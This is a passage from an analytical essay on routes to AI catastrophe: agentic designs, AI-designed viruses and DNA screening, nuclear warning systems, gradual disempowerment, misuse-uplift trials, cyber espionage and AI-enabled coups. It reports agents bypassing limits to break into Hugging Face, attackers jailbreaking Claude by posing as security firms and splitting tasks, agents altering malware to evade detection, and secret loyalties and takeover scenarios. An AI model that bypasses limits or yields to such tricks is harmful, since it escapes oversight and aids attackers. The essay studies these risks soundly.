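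This is a problem for both Carlsmith's hope that people would respond to small accidents and Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary controls. A control that works only when a company is not in a hurry offers limited protection in a competitive industry. Marcus blames the company's management and adds that the agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". That's true in one sense, since OpenAI trained them to solve problems persistently, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. They bypassed limits while pursuing a difficult goal, much as Bengio had predicted two years earlier. The incidents also provide evidence about the habits that training produces, which the counting argument lacked.

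We can learn much less from the incidents about whether such failures could grow enough to disempower humanity. If OpenAI is right that the break-ins were a by-product of the tests, the agents had no reason to keep their access after the tests ended. Carlsmith's later premises require systems that pursue power for longer and keep it while people try to take it back.

### Designs without a single powerful agent

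If agency is more dangerous than generality, developers might keep the general abilities and leave out the agent. K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a drug, another might check it for side effects and a third might plan a trial, with people deciding what to do with the results. Some would build new services when people needed them. Together the services could do almost anything a superintelligence could, but no single system would pursue a long-term goal of its own.

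Drexler's proposal fits Carlsmith's doubt about whether companies will need planning agents. But services can combine into a less bounded system. Each agent in the Hugging Face attack was working on a test, but hundreds of them shared information and together did something nobody had assigned to any of them. Drexler could fairly reply that these agents were not services in his sense, because they could choose their own methods and communicate freely. His design therefore depends on limiting how the parts interact as well as what each one does.

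In a 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors proposed a different approach, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. The system would have no goals. A researcher could ask how likely a treatment was to work, but the Scientist AI would not run the trial, raise money for it or try to persuade the regulator.

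The main objection to both designs is that users will want agents. Someone who asks for a holiday plan would often rather have the holiday booked, and a company that has to approve every step will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will also tend to be more intelligent, because they can choose what to look up, what to try and what to learn from. A programmer can also easily turn a good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and connecting the answers to software that carries them out.

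The objection is strong, and companies already sell agents widely. Bengio acknowledges in his replies to critics that solving the control problem would not be absolutely necessary if every country and company could agree to avoid risky experiments. Without such an agreement, a safe design has to compete with designs that do more.

His more practical suggestion is to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. The limit has to be very strict when there are many agents. If 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and the guardrail allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the permitted actions could still cause one serious harm a day on average. The estimates must also be accurate for actions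 unlike any the guardrail has seen, which may be nearly as hard as making the agent safe. Still, this design lets users keep their agents, so it is more likely to be adopted than one that requires giving them up.

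## Catastrophe without general intelligence

Building a narrow AI system that isn't an agent removes only some of the danger, because people can supply the goals and many of the abilities it lacks. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if AI abilities remain as uneven as they are now, the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and poor at everything else. Its main example is an expert who wants to make a biological weapon. The expert needs a model that is very good at biology, but can plan, keep secrets and run a laboratory without the model's help.

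The claim is therefore about a tool together with its users, and how far it holds depends on how much the users still have to do. That amount differs considerably between a model that designs viruses, a system that warns of missile attacks, and the many ordinary AI systems that companies and governments are adopting.

### Viruses and toxins

King, Driscoll and colleagues used specialised models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. These models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The team used a well-studied phage, ΦX174, as a template. They released the work, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

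CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, reports that the team built nearly 300 of the designs and got 16 working viruses. A mixture of the new phages killed *E. coli* strains that had evolved resistance to the natural phage used as the template, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

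Writing a whole genome that works is a real achievement, because a single mutation can ruin even a very small one, but it is a long way from designing a pandemic. According to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, the new phages were more than 90% similar to known ones. A coronavirus genome is more than five times as long as ΦX174's, and CAS notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. About 95% of the phage designs failed. A laboratory can tolerate that failure rate when the viruses are harmless to people and quick to test, but testing designs for a human pathogen would be slower and far more dangerous, and a design model can't do that testing.

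Developers can also make the models less useful to an attacker. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that the developers of Evo 2, one of the models behind the phages, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. The model then did poorly on proteins from human viruses. But the developers released it openly, so they can't control what other people train it on.

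Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers don't know how training data translate into ability. A model might need data on a particular kind of virus to design one, or it might extrapolate from more general data, in which case withholding the most sensitive data would achieve much less. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues still want to restrict access to data that could teach a model to make viruses more infectious, more harmful or harder to treat. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University go further. They think researchers should never use such data to generate genomes for pathogens of people, animals or plants. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes their commentary.

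A digital genome can't have any biological effect until someone makes it into DNA. Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies, many of which check whether a requested sequence could produce something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested these checks on toxins they had redesigned with AI, and thousands of the redesigned versions passed. The team worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to improve the screening software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the improved version caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

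The remaining 3% is hard to interpret because the sequences existed only on computers and nobody knows how well the proteins would have worked. Toxins also can't spread from person to person, so the study is more relevant to defences against poisoning than against a pandemic. It shows that software which looks for a resemblance to known threats becomes less reliable once AI can produce unfamiliar sequences that might have the same effect. Screening companies will need to predict what a sequence would do, and to repeat this kind of test as design tools improve.

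Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government published a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both customers and orders. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days. The bioengineer Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money to carry out the policy.

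The policy leaves out researchers without federal funding. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress could close that gap with legislation already in draft. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. This is plausible for large suppliers, but a supplier with no American customers would have little reason to comply. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that screening was only one of many tools, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics, whether or not AI was involved.

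### Nuclear warning and command

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Nobody would have called the system intelligent, but its error could have killed millions of people because the Soviet Union might have responded with nuclear weapons.

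AI could interpret satellite and radar data faster than older software, and perhaps more accurately. But it could also make errors, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond when something goes wrong. Leaders who believe missiles are on the way may already have only minutes to decide.

A more accurate warning system could make an accidental war more likely, because people tend to trust machines too readily, which is called automation bias. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an old system gives one false alarm every ten years, and commanders act on one false alarm in 1,000. They would launch by mistake once every 10,000 years on average. A new system gives only one false alarm a century, but commanders have come to trust it and act on one in 50. They would then launch by mistake once every 5,000 years,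 twice as often as before.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), describes three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions. AI could deceive leaders with propaganda that convinced them a strike was necessary, or with false technical data. Or, if safeguards were weak, an advanced AI could take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through computer networks. Only the last of these clearly needs an AI with broad abilities. In the first case, a narrow system could lead to a strike by misreading a radar signal. In the second, a person could deceive leaders using a good tool for faking data.

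The most obvious place to break this chain is the human decision to launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. The 2022 commitment is broader because it also covers the information leaders receive. Neither statement included a way to check whether the governments were complying.

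A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has five minutes to decide and every screen shows the output of the same model. Petrov could overrule his system because he knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start. Anyone relying on human control should therefore ask whether the person in charge has enough time and independent information to do the same. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent reviews, audit logs and tests of how people actually work with AI in systems connected with nuclear weapons. These precautions are a small burden compared with the risk, and they are useful whatever one forecasts about AGI.

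### Slow accumulation

Some researchers think many ordinary AI systems could together cause a catastrophe that none of them could cause alone. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which a very powerful AI causes suddenly, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society over many years until a shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

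Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals get into people's homes through networked devices. Surveillance discourages dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

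The scenario illustrates well how the same shock can do more damage to a divided society than to a healthy one. It is a less convincing example of small harms adding up, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe in any society. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But connections also let people send help, and the world recovered from COVID-19. The scenario shows how a collapse might spread but doesn't establish that it would be permanent.

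In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over society without any collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to give them a say.

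This change can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets a faster, cheaper AI decide. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs or their power. Young people may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, leaving employers even more dependent on AI.

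Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people's total income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy, including activity that serves only AI systems, grows by 10%. After 30 years, their income has risen by 81%, but their share of the economy has fallen by about 90%. Most people might not notice anything wrong. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

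Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show society moving towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, so the trend could slow, reverse or branch. Workers and voters have often forced governments to change how companies used a new technology, which supports his point.

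The criticism is slightly unfair to both accounts. Kasirzadeh does include resistance, but in her account it leads governments to increase surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, but argue that economic, political and cultural pressures could reinforce one another faster than people could respond. They may be right, but they support this political prediction mainly with an argument about incentives. Jedlička's own view isn't especially reassuring either, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke major social conflict.

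*Gradual Disempowerment* also supports the idea of catastrophe without general intelligence less than it first appears to. It describes AI that outcompetes people in almost every role, from economic work and decision-making to art and companionship, which comes close to most definitions of AGI. The scenario involves no sudden takeover, but it still requires this broad ability. The ability could be spread across thousands of specialised systems instead of belonging to one AGI, in which case no single system would ever cross the threshold that people were watching for.

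### Catastrophe or extinction

RAND's study is a useful test of how far these dangers could go. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would want to.

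They concluded that nuclear weapons probably could not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

RAND found pathogens harder to dismiss. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would then have to find and kill them. RAND could not rule out this scenario or decide how likely it was.

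The third scenario was deliberate climate engineering. A few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which ordinary carbon emissions would not do. People produce more plastic than that each year. RAND considered this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run an enormous chemical industry and hide its purpose from the rest of the world, and a superhuman ability to design molecules would solve neither problem.

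RAND found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. A virus-design model has none of these. An AI with all four would need to plan, deceive people and repair its own infrastructure, so it would be much more like the agents Carlsmith worries about than a specialised tool.

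Physical control may become easier to gain. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". But a person would still have to write that update, or an AI would need the general ability to write it.

A superintelligence might invent a method that RAND didn't consider in its extinction study. This is a reasonable objection to applying the study to AGI, but it has little force for narrow systems, which can't search for new ways to cause extinction. A more important limitation here is that RAND studied only extinction. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone, and gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

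Survivors would not necessarily be safe. RAND noted that a less lethal pathogen could still cause extinction if someone also used nuclear weapons against the remaining population centres. A small population living in the ruins of a collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The risk of extinction is therefore higher than the number of survivors after the first attack would suggest, though causing extinction on purpose would still take a determined actor.

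| Route | Worst outcome with a reasonable case behind it | Who or what supplies the general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised biological models | A deliberate pandemic; RAND could not rule out extinction | Skilled scientists, perhaps with help from a general-purpose model |
| AI in nuclear warning and command | Nuclear war, with survivors | Commanders and political leaders |
| Accumulating harms | Collapse across many countries, perhaps not permanent | The people and institutions that use AI |
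| Gradual disempowerment | Permanent loss of human power | AI that can do nearly all human work, in one system or many |

Nuclear war fits Transformer's claim best. Commanders and leaders already have the authority, the weapons and the general knowledge, so a narrow system would only have to mislead them at the wrong moment to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody involved wanted one.

The biological route is a weaker example of catastrophe without general intelligence, at least for now. Expert scientists chose the template for the phages, built the designs and tested them, and an attacker would need people with comparable skills who also wanted to cause mass death. Bloomfield thinks that future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design, which would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. The specialised model would then be dangerous largely because a general-purpose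 model was helping someone use it.

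## People misusing general-purpose models

A chatbot adds little risk by explaining something dangerous that the user could easily have found in a textbook. Researchers therefore try to measure misuse uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with other available means.

### Measuring misuse

The measured risk of a model depends on what a study treats as already available. Most studies compare people who use a model with people who have only the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares novices using Beam, a new model from the company Reflection, with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. That is a sensible way to decide whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but if every company compares its new model with the best existing one, small increases can add up unnoticed. Five releases that each raised an attacker's chances by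 a fifth would multiply them by about 2.5.

The number of people who gain an ability matters as much as how much each of them gains. Suppose ten experts each have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, and 10,000 novices each have a 0.01% chance. On average, each group will carry out one attack. If AI doubles everyone's chances, each group will carry out one more on average, even though each expert's chance rises by ten percentage points and each novice's by only a hundredth of a point.

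A trial of a few hundred people could not detect a change as small as the one in the novices' chances, so researchers have to test easier tasks and guess how far the results apply to real attacks. The example also assumes that all attacks are equally bad, though an expert might make a much deadlier weapon. And if the novices had no way to get the materials, their chances would be zero, and doubling them would make no difference.

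Defenders can use AI too, so measuring only how much it helps attackers would not show whether people had become less safe. Suppose criminals need ten days to exploit a new software flaw and a company needs 30 days to repair it, so the company is exposed for 20 days. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, the exposure falls to ten days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day but the company still takes 30 because it has to test the repair, the exposure rises to 29 days.

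### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half, chosen at random, could use both the internet and the leading models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, while the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus.

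Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

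So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved so hard, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 superforecasters and specialists, taken before the results came out. The forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they too overestimated both the novices and the models.

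Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. This seems to support Dreyfus's view that much skill is tacit. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also to blame. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they studied the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task. The task began with choosing materials, which required only a computer.

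Only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, so the completion rate looked like 21% and practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

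The people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work, so the others might not have reached 41% with better advice. Still, developers can correct a model's advice more easily than they can improve a novice's manual skill, and a trial of mid-2025 models is a poor guide to what novices could do with late-2026 models. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. But the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention.

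### Planning and problem-solving

AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biosecurity-related collections. Their answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four collections that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

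The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Novices could therefore gain more from the same models by learning when to trust them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these results with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

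Solving set problems is also different from planning an attack. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without a model. Some participants used the model from the start, some never used it, and others used it only to revise plans they had made without it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions in the plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological attacks.

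A model can perform at an expert's level without giving much uplift if people can find similar instructions elsewhere. The scenarios also involved attacks with at least 100 casualties, a threshold far below the scale of a catastrophe.

All these trials tested novices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that results depend heavily on who takes part and what resources they have. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and may need help with only one difficult step. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, and adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

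CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This doesn't show that they intended to make a weapon or that they would have needed AI to make one. Developers have started to test how much laboratory work a model can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, which used simulated experiments on harmless organisms. If models can eventually direct automated laboratories, a novice's lack of practical skill will matter less.

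### Cyberattacks

The most direct evidence on cyberattacks comes from real campaigns. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

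The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting through stolen data. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and had divided the attack into tasks that each looked innocent.

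If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The actual gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results or exaggerated its findings, and the operators had to check its claims. A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked some of these targets without AI. Claude therefore mainly increased how much an existing group could do, rather than enabling a new group to attack.

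Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers with fewer resources doing similar things. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims, and Anthropic thinks these would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A related theft of login credentials from more than 40 organisations took about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

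A Russian-speaking espionage group also used AI agents to evade security software. When the software began to recognise the group's malicious programs, the agents changed them until it no longer did. In the past, a new detection method could force attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, attackers can now adapt faster than defenders can respond.

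These cases show that attackers find AI useful, but unlike a controlled trial, they don't measure how much it helps, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without it. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and it can see only how its own models are used. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malicious software or other tools for attacks. Attackers whom Anthropic failed to detect may have behaved differently.

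None of the cyberattacks in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against such use. The report therefore doesn't show what attackers could do with the best AI if those safeguards failed or someone stole the models.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company says the hackers spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool, and its own AI tools (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, 2026). The FBI blamed North Korea.

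People disagree about how much AI contributed. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. The security executive Ori Segal, interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the victim's AI was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI.

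Both accounts could be true, but if Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that misusing AI models makes hackers more capable. The FBI had already blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so these hackers were dangerous before the latest models appeared. The Binance theft is better evidence that companies become more vulnerable when they give AI tools access to important systems. Refusals built into the attacker's chatbot would not have stopped Binance's own tools from being hijacked.

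The theft was enormous but not a catastrophe. Binance said within days that it had replaced 98% of the affected assets. People might not recover so easily from a long attack on power or water systems.

### Governments and company leaders

Some of the most powerful people who might misuse general-purpose models already control armies, police forces or AI companies. They may not need a public chatbot, and a company's safeguards may not restrain its own leaders.

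People who seize power by force have always needed many others to cooperate, and those soldiers and officials can refuse orders, warn the public or change sides. In August 1991, hardliners failed to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Even established dictatorships need a lot of staff. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees in a country of 16 million people. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would need far fewer willing people.

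Tom Davidson, who also studied the feedback loop in AI research, developed this argument with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Automated AI research makes exclusive access more plausible, because one company might pull far ahead before outsiders noticed.

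The argument's main weakness is that a coup usually needs physical force. An army would probably take years to hand over its weapons to machines, and opponents could object or build their own AI. These obstacles offer less protection against secret loyalties, which might not be discovered until too late, or against a government already in office, which could silence its opponents without a coup.

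There is already some evidence of AI-assisted repression. The misuse that Anthropic disrupted included surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. This does not show that AI can secure a government's power permanently, and controlled experiments cannot test whether it can. The case for taking the danger seriously therefore depends mostly on the argument that AI could reduce a government's need for people's cooperation. That argument is strong because it requires only that AI becomes able to do the work of those who might otherwise refuse.

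### The price of obedience

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that preventing an AI from taking over could make it easier for people to take over. They define AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people, which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI. Such a system might disempower humanity if it pursued unintended goals, but a dictator couldn't use it to carry out a long plan. If it reliably did what its operators wanted, it could let them dominate everyone else.

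They don't think this tradeoff is inevitable. If an AGI acted in everyone's interests, it would refuse to help one group subjugate the rest. But many current alignment methods give developers more control over a model's behaviour without limiting what they use that control for. For example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with enough access can use similar training to remove the refusals. Designing a system to accept correction makes it easier to fix mistakes in its goals, but also easier to give it worse goals.

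The tradeoff between preventing misuse and keeping a model correctable is much sharper when the people misusing it are in charge of it than when they are ordinary users. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it less useful to a terrorist, so alignment can reduce the risk of misuse by users as well as the risk from the model's own goals. But a company's leaders can retrain the model to comply. To stop them, it would have to resist its own developers, who might then be unable to correct it if its goals turned out to be wrong.

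This is a good reason to limit what any one leader can do with a powerful model, but not to stop working on alignment. Suppose alignment research cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% and raised the risk of a human takeover from 3% to 5%. If both couldn't happen, the total risk would fall from 13% to 9%. The research would increase the total only if it raised the risk of a human takeover by more than six percentage points. The real figures are unknown. Companies would train models to follow instructions anyway to sell them, so much of the extra misuse would happen even without safety research.

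Some measures avoid the tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing competitive races and requiring independent risk assessments before release, since these could reduce both dangers. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is harder to judge because it gives more people a chance to misuse the model but also makes it harder for a few people to monopolise powerful AI.

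### When the misused tool is an agent

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argues that once someone misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful, it may behave much like an agent that decided to do the same thing by itself.

Ngo thinks the technical work on misuse and misalignment also overlaps. Developers need to monitor both what people ask of a model and what the model does, and can use much of the same infrastructure for both. Detecting an AI that is waiting for a chance to betray its developers is similar to detecting one that a person has secretly trained to misbehave when it receives a signal. He therefore prefers to talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. It often won't matter whether the people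 or the AI systems are in charge.

The 2025 espionage campaign supports him. Claude carried out most of the operation, and a victim trying to remove an intruder from its network would have needed much the same defences if the AI had acted without human orders. Human misuse and an AI acting alone differ more before an attack begins. Governments can threaten people with prison, cut off their money or persuade an accomplice to inform on them. None of this is likely to work on an AI acting alone, whose developers would have to find out what went wrong in training. Investigators also need to know whether arresting the operators will end the attack.

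Ngo's argument applies less well when a person does most of the work, as the novices in the laboratory trial had to. His definition also fits some dangers poorly. Someone who releases a pathogen out of hatred may not want power, and an elected government can entrench itself through laws its supporters consider legitimate.

An older essay, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to dividing risks into accidents and misuse for a different reason. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. A company that rushes out a system despite warnings has not misused it in the ordinary sense, but calling the resulting harm an accident would excuse the company too easily.

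Ngo and the defenders of the tradeoff disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of work. Monitoring, secure computers and limits on an agent's access can protect against both misuse and misalignment. Making an AI more obedient protects against misalignment but can worsen misuse by its owners.

Ngo's distinction between small and large actors is more useful, because misuse by the two can call for opposite policies. People who fear terrorists may want to restrict access to powerful models. But a state that makes biological weapons will have AI whether or not companies publish their models, and Ngo points out that open models might help others defend themselves against such a state.

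Some kinds of misuse depend on AGI much more than others. A skilled attacker might need only an existing model, whereas a ruler who wanted to replace an army and a civil service would need AI that could do most of their work. Someone who mainly fears the second kind has good reason to worry about AGI, even if it always follows orders.

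## Weighing the risks against each other

A government with limited money has to decide which AI dangers to work on first. For each danger, it needs to estimate how likely a disaster is, how many people it would harm, and how much extra effort would reduce the risk. People who argue publicly about AGI often mention only one of these.

### A worked comparison

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so if AGI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the expected deaths are

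0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million.

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that someone will misuse AI to kill 10 million people. The expected deaths are

0.20 × 10 million = 2 million.

The misuse disaster is 20 times as likely, but AGI accounts for 41 times as many expected deaths. On these figures, misuse ranks first by expected deaths alone only if the chance of extinction from AGI is below about 0.024%, or one in 4,100. If that chance is 0.01%, for example, AGI's expected deaths fall to 820,000.

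Expected deaths measure the size of a risk. The benefit of working on it is

expected deaths × share of the risk that the extra effort removes.

Suppose spending another $1 billion on AGI safety would remove a thousandth of a 1% extinction risk, while spending it on DNA screening and hospitals would remove a tenth of the misuse risk. The AGI work would prevent 82,000 expected deaths and the misuse work 200,000, so the money should go to DNA screening and hospitals even though AGI is the larger risk. These shares are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, which also change over time because the first people to work on a problem tend to find the easiest improvements.

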